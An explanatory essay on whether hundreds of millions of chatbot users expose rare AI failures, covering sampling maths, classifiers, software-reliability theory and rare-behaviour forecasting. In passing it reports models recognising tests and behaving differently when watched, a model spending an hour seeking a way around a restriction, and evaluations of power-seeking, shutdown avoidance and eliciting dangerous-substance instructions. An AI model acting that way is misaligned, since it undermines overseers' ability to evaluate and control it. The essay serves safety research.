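# Whether Hundreds of Millions of Chatbot Users Make Rare AI Failures Observable

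## The claim that mass use exposes rare failures

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022 and which more than a billion people now use each week. Like its competitors, it runs on a large language model, a statistical system that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and writes its replies a word or so at a time. Before releasing a new model, developers test it on questions with known answers and have people try to provoke bad behaviour from it, a practice the industry calls red teaming. Some failures get past these tests and are first seen when the public uses the model.

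OpenAI treats the chance to observe rare failures as a reason to release early. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successive systems to the public and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. A rare failure is unwanted behaviour that appears in a very small share of messages, such as one in a million. A test of ten thousand prompts has about a 1% chance of producing such a failure even once, while users who send billions of messages a day will produce it thousands of times a day. People disagree about how many of these failures anyone notices, and what a developer can do after noticing one.

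### The case for wide release

The argument begins with the gaps in testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI write that most evaluations cover too few situations, that these situations are unlike the ones users create, and that models can generally recognise them as tests. A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

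Ordinary users write in great numbers, about things no tester thought of, and without trying to test anything. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that six months after signing up a user has tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as at the start. A team of testers would find it hard to reproduce that variety. Even the newest substitute for release depends on conversations from earlier releases. This method, deployment simulation, which OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replays those conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will fail.

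The rest of the argument is that keeping a model in the laboratory only delays the discovery of its flaws. If later systems resemble present ones closely enough to share some of those flaws, the developer will find them later, in a more capable system that can do more damage. By releasing the weaker system now, the developer can learn from them while a bad reply is, for the most part, something a person can read and ignore.

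That reasoning holds only if capabilities grow gradually and the harm done along the way is tolerable. The second condition is now harder to take for granted. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) describes an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that comes with ChatGPT subscriptions, signs in to websites with saved passwords and, for subscribers in the United States, can authorise purchases. A mistake by such an agent may have consequences before anyone reads its output.

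### How OpenAI came to the position

OpenAI began with the opposite policy, at first withholding its early language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious uses. It changed course with its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it gave outside developers and researchers access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software call the model.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) draws on two years of deployment. Before release, the company had worried mostly about political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, malicious software, and it had designed its rules and detection around those risks. It then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected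 so many of them.

A footnote to the review gives a perhaps better example, in which OpenAI learned from actual use that a safeguard needed correcting. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short pieces amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It also found that the standard academic test sets often had little to do with the misuse it was seeing.

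This is good evidence that experience is a better guide than forecasting, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The cases concern people who deliberately misused a model, whereas a rare failure is something the model does wrong, and part of the surprise was how common some misuse was. The evidence also doesn't come from mass use. GPT-3 started as a private beta with a waiting list, and OpenAI said it wanted to learn as much as possible at small scale before launching anything larger. OpenAI closed by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

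By 2025 OpenAI had set out a rationale for this practice in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI able to do most of what people can do, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, the only sensible preparation would be to practice by treating weak systems with more caution than they need, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

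OpenAI qualifies its statement in ways that critics could use. It warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, which weakens the inference from current models' failures to those of future models. It also expects that some future models may carry unacceptable risks. It might test those models in secure settings, give only trusted users access, or keep the models to itself and release things they have made. OpenAI's version of the argument therefore does not support releasing every model to everyone.

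The most recent statement comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which says that fixed tests cannot anticipate every behaviour and that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". That deployment was limited, closely monitored use inside OpenAI of a model that works unattended for long periods. It supports the view that real tasks bring out things that tests do not, but it has no bearing on what hundreds of millions of users add, because only OpenAI used the model.

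None of these three documents states the one-in-a-million version of the argument, but they imply it. If tests miss behaviour that use reveals, and some of that behaviour is simply rare, then more use should reveal more of it. However, the step from "use" to "mass use" is based on arithmetic, and OpenAI's worked examples come from small, closely monitored groups of users.

### How many messages there are

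The most reliable count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which uses OpenAI's internal data. Users on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in late June 2024 and 2,627 million a day a year later. In July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. These totals agree well with the round figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI gave the news site Axios. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* later repeated that figure and gave a comparable number of one billion for December 2024.

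OpenAI has since published new figures for users, but apparently not for messages. It put weekly users above one billion in August 2026 and at 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If these users write as often as the average user did in July 2025, they would now send around 4.4 billion messages a day. This extrapolation could easily be off by a billion in either direction.

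The count is also incomplete. It leaves out the plans that OpenAI sells to businesses and schools, and it leaves out the API, through which, as OpenAI reported when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, more than 15 billion tokens pass every minute. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word.)

At the 2025 level of traffic, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,600 times a day. Even uncommon uses involve many messages. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but that share of the June 2025 traffic is roughly 50 million messages a day. Nearly 80% of conversations, however, fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. Much of the traffic must therefore be people asking for similar things, and the number of different situations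 grows more slowly than the number of messages.

### Kinds of rare failure

How much the volume helps depends on why a failure is rare.

Some failures are random slips. As Chatterji and colleagues describe it, a language model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next word, and the chatbot builds its reply from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a sound answer almost every time and a bad one very occasionally. Such a slip could happen to any user on any prompt, and doubling the number of messages doubles the number of slips, so the argument that mass use exposes rare failures fits this kind best. These slips are hard to investigate, though, because a developer who reruns the prompt will probably get a good answer.

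Other failures need a trigger, which is some feature of the input or the situation. It might be an odd phrase, a particular language or a very long conversation. The failure may be nearly certain with the trigger and impossible without it, so the overall failure rate mostly measures how often users supply the trigger. Until someone does, the failure is latent, meaning that the system is disposed to show it but has not yet shown it. One of the incidents in OpenAI's July 2026 post came after a model had spent an hour looking for a way around a restriction, a condition that short questions would not have created, however many users asked them.

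A slight bias is a different kind of problem because it appears only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot might recommend one of two equally good brands of running shoe 52% of the time. Each reply is acceptable, so no user has reason to complain, and the bias changes only about two answers in a hundred. More conversations make it easier to measure, but only for someone who can compare thousands of them. In practice, that is the company that holds the logs, the stored records of users' conversations and of the system's actions.

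### From occurrence to attribution

"Observable" can mean several things. Suppose, for example, that a parent asks a chatbot in Kazakh about a child's medicine, and the chatbot gives the adult dose.

The *occurrence* of the failure is the wrong reply itself, whether or not anyone learns of it. *Detection* means that someone able to act on the failure recognises it as one. A parent who trusts the answer has not detected the failure. A pharmacist's report of the reply may lead to detection if it reaches someone at the company who understands it. *Diagnosis* means finding the cause, which might be a badly translated leaflet in the training data, a software fault, or a line in the system prompt (the written instructions that the developer sends to the model with each message).

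*Attribution* means establishing which system, version, operator or user the failure came from. This can be hard. The parent may have been using another company's app, built on OpenAI's API. Chatterji and colleagues note that even within ChatGPT, OpenAI has used many different models and occasionally updates the system prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A screenshot from last spring may therefore show a system that no longer exists. Attribution can come before or after diagnosis, and either can succeed without the other.

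Mass use makes rare failures happen, but observing them also takes people, tools and some way for reports to reach the developer. The simplest is the feedback button under a reply, which depends on the user seeing that something is wrong. Users can also write in. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were among the first signs of a serious failure, although the senders did not think anything had failed.

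Developers can also search for failures with a classifier, an automatic program, often a language model, that labels messages as showing or not showing a given behaviour. By 2022 OpenAI had built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. A classifier can check far more messages than staff could read, but it searches only for behaviours its makers have defined, and it wrongly flags some harmless messages, which are called false positives.

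The developer can also draw a sample from its logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* took its main sample from about 1.1 million conversations over more than a year, with one message from each. That is equivalent to less than 0.05% of a single day's traffic in June 2025. To protect privacy, no human read any of the messages. The sample also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. The study was about habits rather than failures, but a safety team that sampled under the same rules would have the same blind spots.

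The last route is through the press and researchers outside the company. They work mostly from what users give them because real conversations are private and outside evaluators generally cannot see them, as OpenAI concedes on its alignment blog.

Critics of the claim make three objections. Nobody examines most conversations, so a failure can occur thousands of times without anyone detecting it. The conditions that trigger some failures may never arise in consumer use, however many users there are. And a developer that sees a failure may still be unable to explain it or trace it to its source.

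## Probability and sampling: how often a rare failure occurs and how often it is seen

The same formula gives the chance that a rare failure occurs and the chance that somebody sees it, but the first calculation uses the number of all messages users send, while the second uses only the number that somebody examines.

### The chance of at least one failure

Call the failure rate p, and suppose for now that every message has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others. A single message avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and n messages all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n messages is therefore

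1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, e^(−pn) must equal 0.05, so pn must be almost exactly 3, which takes about 3/p messages. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

ChatGPT users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message occurs about 2,500 times a day. There is a 95% chance of at least one such failure in three million messages, which users send in under two minutes. Even a one-in-a-billion failure will probably occur within a day. Advocates of wide release are therefore clearly right that rare failures will occur.

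Suppose the developer draws a random sample of 200,000 messages from the day's traffic and has people read them all. On average the sample contains 0.2 failures, and the chance that it contains at least one is 18%. A sample of 1.3 million messages, a little larger than the main sample in *How People Use ChatGPT*, raises the chance to 73%.

That calculation does not depend on the number of users. If traffic doubled, the failure would occur 5,000 times a day, but the sample of 200,000 messages would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one. More users make a failure easier to detect only if the developer also examines more messages or if users report it.

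| Failure rate | Failures a day at 2.5 billion messages | Chance that a sample of 200,000 contains one | Chance that a sample of 1.3 million contains one | Messages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 18% | 73% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 2% | 12% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3 billion |

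By the rule of three, a developer that examines n messages and finds no failure can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. For 200,000 messages that limit is 15 in a million, which at this traffic would allow up to 37,500 failures a day. One failure in 200,000 messages is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.13 to 28 in a million. To estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, the developer has to extrapolate, for instance from the replies that came closest to failing.

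The developer's chances of seeing a rare failure improve as samples add up. Reading 200,000 new messages a day adds up to three million after fifteen days, so a persistent one-in-a-million failure will very likely turn up within about two weeks. By then it will have happened about 37,500 times, which may be acceptable for a garbled recipe but not for a wrong dose of a child's medicine.

This is the best case because it assumes that readers recognise every failure they see and that any message could be sampled. If readers recognise only half of the failures, the developer must examine twice as many messages. Sampling cannot detect a failure that occurs only in conversations the developer is not allowed to read, however large the sample.

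Independence is the other doubtful assumption. Failures can cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong once may keep going wrong. Suppose the day's 2.5 billion messages come in conversations of ten, and the 2,500 failures all fall in 250 of those conversations. A developer that samples 20,000 whole conversations still reads 200,000 messages, but its chance of seeing the failure is 2% instead of 18%. Sampling single messages avoids this problem, but a reply that is harmful in context can look ordinary alone.

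A different calculation applies to a slight bias, such as recommending one of two equally good brands of running shoe 52% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 5,000 recommendations to have an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50%. A random sample of the logs might contain fewer than ten conversations about those two brands, but anyone who suspects the bias can ask the chatbot 5,000 times in an afternoon, without any help from the public.

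### Checking every message with a classifier

People cannot read 2.5 billion messages a day, but a classifier can check them all. The problem then becomes false positives rather than unexamined messages.

A classifier that caught every real failure and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages would raise 2.5 million false alarms and 2,500 true ones each day, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. The proportion would be lower if the classifier missed some failures. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would still leave a hundred false alarms for every real failure. This happens because failures are rare, not because of any particular weakness in the classifier. There are 999,999 harmless messages for each bad one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

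How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to do. If it wants to act on every failure, for example by warning each affected user, its staff must check 2.5 million alarms a day. If it only wants to learn that the failure exists, the classifier may still be excellent for choosing which messages to read. One alarm in a thousand is a real failure, so by the rule of three, reading about 3,000 randomly drawn alarms gives a 95% chance of finding one. Without the classifier, the same chance requires reading about three million messages.

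For the larger task, the developer can pass the flagged messages to a slower, more accurate model, perhaps one that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this model also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its errors are independent of the first classifier's, and each of the two catches 90% of real failures. Human reviewers would then receive 2,500 of the 2.5 million false alarms and 2,025 of the 2,500 real failures, so about 45% of the messages they read would be real failures.

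The computing is fairly cheap because the second model checks only a thousandth of the traffic. Even if it costs a hundred times as much per message as the first, it adds only a tenth to the bill. Human review is more expensive. At a minute each, the remaining 4,500 or so alarms take about 75 hours a day to read, which is work for nine or ten full-time staff for one kind of failure. The two checks together also miss 475 real failures, and users lose some privacy because strangers read their conversations.

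This estimate rests on a weak assumption, that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The harmless messages that fool the first classifier are things like a novelist's dialogue or a nurse's question about overdoses, which look like failures to almost any checker. If the second model wrongly confirms 5% of them as failures instead of 0.1%, 125,000 false alarms remain, and a reader has to go through about sixty alarms to find each real failure. Reading them all would take more than 250 people.

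A second check doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought to define, so the developer still has to find those by reading samples or waiting for complaints.

### Failures that need a trigger

So far every message has had the same chance of going wrong. For a failure that needs a trigger, p is the product of two chances:

p = q × f,

where q is the chance that a message supplies the trigger and f is the chance of failure once the trigger is present.

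Two failures with the same p can differ greatly in how easy they are to reproduce. Suppose one in a million messages contains a certain odd phrase, and the model always fails on it. Suppose also that one in ten messages asks for medical advice, and the model fails on one in 100,000 of those. Each failure happens 2,500 times a day. A tester who knows the phrase can reproduce the first with a single prompt. A tester who knows that the second occurs in medical advice would still need to ask about 300,000 medical questions for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

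Conventional software lies at one end of this range. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that once a program has failed on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody repairs the fault, so f is 1. It is uncertain when a user will next supply such an input. This is a reason for some caution in applying results about software to chatbots, for which both q and f can take any value.

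When the trigger's frequency per message, q, is very small, even mass use makes little difference. If one message in a trillion contains the trigger, users supply it about once in 400 days. When q is zero, the chance of seeing the failure, 1 − (1 − 0)^n, is zero for any number of messages n. The trigger could be something ordinary, such as a date that has not arrived, a tool that the developer has not yet connected to the chatbot, or a password that only one person knows.

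q can also change. If a phrase that nobody used last week spreads on social media until one message in 10,000 contains it, a failure with f equal to 1 goes from never happening to happening 250,000 times a day, even though the model hasn't changed. A record with no failures can therefore mislead. If three million messages are examined without a failure, q × f is probably below one in a million, but f could still be 1.

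Software engineers met the same difficulty long ago. Littlewood writes that nobody can test a program in one environment and use the statistical models to predict its reliability in another. Brady, Anderson and Ball calculate in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* that if a team runs t tests on one-tenth of a uniform program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had spread 10t tests over the whole program. The other nine-tenths are no more reliable than before, and the team's measurements contain almost no information about them.

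Their result suggests giving less weight to the number of messages, since the ten-thousandth request to tidy up an email tests very little that is new, but it also suggests that having many different users helps. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that when one tester passes "finished" software to another, the new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. A million new users in a country where the chatbot was previously unavailable may reveal more failures than a hundred million additional messages from existing users.

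### Why new kinds of failure become harder to find

A developer has less use for the 2,501st example of a known failure than for the first example of an unknown one. To count kinds of failure instead of single failures, give each kind i its own rate p_i. By the formula above, the chance that it appears at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding these chances over all the kinds gives the expected number found:

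S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Nobody can calculate S(n) directly, because nobody knows the rates of kinds that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate it, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose staff have sorted 2,000 confirmed failures into kinds, and 120 of the kinds have only one example. Each of those 120 failures would have been of a new kind if it had arrived last, and none of the other 1,880 would have been. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is therefore about 120/2,000, or 6%. In general, the Good–Turing estimate is the share of observed failures that belong to kinds seen only once.

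The estimate is useful because it doesn't require guessing how many kinds of failure exist. But it gives only the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, which may be small even when hundreds of kinds remain unseen, if each is rare enough. It doesn't account for severity. It also assumes that the failures are a random sample from continuing use, and a collection of newspaper stories and user complaints is not. A kind of failure whose trigger never occurs has no effect on the estimate.

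How fast S(n) grows depends on how the rates are spread. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost three hundred open-source programs. They compressed the time stamps in their records to work out what would happen if the fuzzer could generate inputs two, four or several hundred times faster. They described each doubling of speed as a doubling of the number of machines and ignored any loss from coordinating them, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

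Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities in 25 test programs from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional new vulnerability required exponentially more machines, because every doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities as the doubling before it. A linear fit against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation in new vulnerabilities found. Some programs benefited even less from added machines. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

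The formula for S(n) shows why. A kind of failure with rate p_i almost certainly stays hidden while n is far below 1/p_i, and almost certainly appears once n is far above it. Suppose the rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, with about the same number of kinds in each tenfold range, such as one in a million to one in ten million. Then each tenfold increase in n uncovers about the same number of new kinds. Böhme and Falk note that their law fails if all kinds are equally likely or if only one remains, and that adding machines then helps much more.

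Suppose chatbot failures are spread in this way, with twenty kinds in each tenfold band of rates. Mass use then quickly reveals most of the kinds it can reveal in this sense. If the first ten days of use reveal twenty kinds that the first day did not, the next ninety days reveal another twenty, and the next nine hundred days reveal twenty more. Doubling the number of users adds about six kinds.

The same assumption gives an estimate of how many kinds of failure occur without being detected. The day's traffic of 2.5 billion messages is 12,500 times the sample of 200,000, or slightly more than four tenfold steps. So on an average day about eighty kinds of failure occur in the traffic but not in the sample. A developer that reads samples therefore has more to gain from reading more of its existing traffic than from acquiring more. The figure of twenty per band is invented, but this conclusion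 doesn't depend on it much, as long as those bands contain some failures.

It may gain still more by searching better. Several security researchers who commented on a draft of Böhme and Falk's results made this point about fuzzing, and one argued that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to look hardest at unusual languages, very long conversations and newly added tools, where each reading is more likely to turn up something new. Human users also help because, unlike a fuzzer, they change what they ask as they learn what the system can do, which raises q for some triggers without anybody planning it.

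### Very rare faults in IBM's software

Fuzzing finds bugs in hours or days, but some faults take centuries to appear on any one machine. The classic data on these faults come from Adams, who in 1984 published an analysis of problem reports for nine of IBM's large software products. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that most bug records include no measure of how much the software was used. IBM had this measure because it charged customers by machine usage.

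In a table that Littlewood reproduces, Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time each would take to cause a failure. Faults in the most frequent class each caused a failure about once in 19 months of use, and they made up about 1% or less of the faults in every product. About a third of the faults in each product belonged to the rarest class, which caused a failure about once in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, per fault.

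This is the best historical support for the claim that mass use exposes rare failures. No laboratory could run a machine for 5,000 years, but if ten thousand customers each have a machine running, a fault of that class will cause a failure somewhere about every six months. IBM's customers also had good reason to report a crash.

The table also shows that these faults cause few of the failures in total. In the first of the nine products, the two most common classes contained 1.9% of the faults, but Adams's rates imply that they caused about two-thirds of the failures. The rarest third of the faults caused less than 1%. A developer whose only aim is to reduce the number of failures should therefore fix the common faults and leave the rest alone. The rare ones are worth finding and fixing only if some are much more harmful than the common ones. That is the usual fear about AI systems, and a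 table of frequencies cannot confirm it or rule it out.

### How far repair can lower the failure rate

Under iterative deployment, a developer finds failures in order to fix them. How reliable would the system become if the developer fixed every observed failure?

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a surprisingly simple upper limit. Take a single fault that causes a failure at rate λ per use, and suppose the developer removes it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after T uses is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is its rate multiplied by its chance of survival:

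λ × e^(−λT).

A fault with a high rate contributes little to this, because the developer has almost certainly removed it already. One with a very low rate has probably survived, but hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/T, and putting that back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate. If the system started with N faults, its expected failure rate after T uses is therefore at most

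N/(eT).

Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, and the developer detects and repairs each one the first time it causes a failure. After one day, T is 2.5 billion, and the expected number of failures the next day is at most 100/e, or about 37. After a hundred days, the expected rate is less than one failure every two days. Under these assumptions, mass use is a very effective way to make a system reliable.

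Bishop and Bloomfield make three strict assumptions: each fault keeps the same rate throughout, which requires users' habits to be stable; removing one fault leaves the others as they were; and the developer detects and corrects any fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault must instead cause d failures before anyone corrects it, they show that the limit becomes d times as high. A developer that relies on its daily sample of 200,000 examines one message in 12,500, so on average a fault causes 12,500 failures before one of them appears in the sample. With d at 12,500, the limit on the second day's failures rises from 37 to about 460,000, because the number of messages examined again replaces the number sent in the calculation.

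Real systems usually do better than these worst cases, which occur only if every fault has the rate 1/T. When Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records from experiments and industry, including a Brazilian telephone exchange, long-run reliability was mostly better than the limit, by less than a factor of ten. There were exceptions. In one experiment, the observation that fell furthest short of the limit came from a fault that a repair had introduced. At the telephone exchanges, reliability dropped after long use, apparently because new installations were using the software in new ways. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming a particular spread of rates.

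Brady and colleagues, who independently reached a similar result, argue that the failure rate in large systems actually does fall in proportion to 1/T over a wide range, and no faster, so halving it takes twice as much use. Improvement can be even slower in practice. Littlewood gives figures for a military-style command and control system in which the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

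The theory assumes that a fault is repaired as soon as somebody sees it fail, which fits a language model less well than ordinary software. Programmers repair a program by changing the lines that contain the fault. A developer that wants to stop a chatbot giving wrong doses can add an instruction or a filter, but changing the model itself requires further training on examples of better answers. This takes time, so the failure continues after somebody has seen it, and the training may make the failure less common without removing it. The assumption is then false even if detection is perfect.

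Further training also breaks the assumption that no new faults appear. It adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so correcting one behaviour can raise the failure rate of another or create a new failure. Ordinary software repairs carry a milder form of this risk. Littlewood (1996) says in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that programmers commonly introduce new faults while trying to fix old ones. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the same limit applies to new faults as to old ones, with T counted from the day the fault was introduced, so a bad repair makes little difference in the long run.

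That answer works for software that stays in use for a long time, but a chatbot's developer may replace the model sooner. Littlewood recommends treating safety-critical software as a new program after any fix and counting only the experience gained since. If the developer of the chatbot with 100 faults kept one model for a year, examined 200,000 messages a day, and immediately repaired every fault it found without side effects, the limit would fall to about 1,300 failures a day. If the developer instead replaced the model every month with a new one that had 100 faults of its own, the limit would never fall below about 15,000.

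The figure of 100 was chosen for convenience. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its lines of code, but there is no agreed unit to count in a language model. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of a system with infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, and find that testing and correction do not change its failure rate. If a chatbot's random slips are closer to this case than to a list of separate bugs, fixing them one at a time will achieve little, and the developer would have to change something that affects a great many of them at once.

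## Experiments that forecast rare failures from small samples

If a developer could predict rare failures from a few thousand test prompts, it would have less reason to let the public find them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict failures that never appeared in the test.

### The chance that one query goes wrong

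A standard test sends each query to the model once and records whether the reply was acceptable. This can miss failures, because a query that the model refused the first time might get a harmful answer the thousandth time. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The most direct way to estimate it is to send the query many times and measure the fraction of replies that are bad. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all the queries that users send.

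Small elicitation probabilities seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when it generated 10,000 random samples for each.

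### From the ten worst queries to a forecast

Suppose a developer has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 test queries. The highest roughly estimates the elicitation probability of the worst query in a thousand, and the tenth highest roughly estimates that of the worst in a hundred. But the developer wants to estimate it for the worst query in a million or a billion.

The method comes from extreme value theory, with which hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel family applies here. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

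ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, each fixed step up in score divides the share of queries above it by the same factor. If S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, its logarithm is therefore close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. One query in n exceeds the score at which S is 1/n. Putting log S = −log n into the equation gives that score as

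ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a much larger n, and convert the score back into a probability. They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, in which a model's errors shrink in a regular way as computing increases. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy motivates this assumption but does not prove it, and the method depends on the line being straight in practice.

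Suppose that, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). Equal steps in score multiply the exponent by a constant, here two-thirds, so the exponents for one query in 10,000, 100,000 and one million are about −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19.

| Queries sent | Forecast for the worst query |
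|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

If all traffic followed this line, the failure rate would be about 1.3 in a million, or about 3,300 failures a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The forecast in this example is also fragile. If the true value for one query in 1,000 were one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%, and the forecast for a billion would fall from 45% to 16%. A few unusual queries among the top ten can easily cause an error of that size.

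### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had tuned only for helpfulness write 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. They then measured how likely four of Anthropic's 2024 models were to reply with one fixed sentence of instructions. A developer can compute that probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by repeated sampling would take millions of replies for every query.

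They forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad reply when each of n queries gets one reply. To forecast the share above a threshold, they measured the probability of a key word in the sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually too small to cross a threshold. They also tried a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so that ordinary queries determined the forecast for the worst ones. Their average errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were as follows.

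| Forecast | Queries tested | Error with the tail line | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one bad reply to 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 19 times | 330 times |

The average error was a factor of 47, but the errors varied widely. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these large misses involved minute probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer that underestimates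 a risk may release a model it should have held back. The tail line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful advice because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues so ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply containing the key word. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When the highest elicitation probability passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

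In the experiment closest to accidental failure, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in medicine, sales and other fields. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the tail line's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve's. When they combined ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

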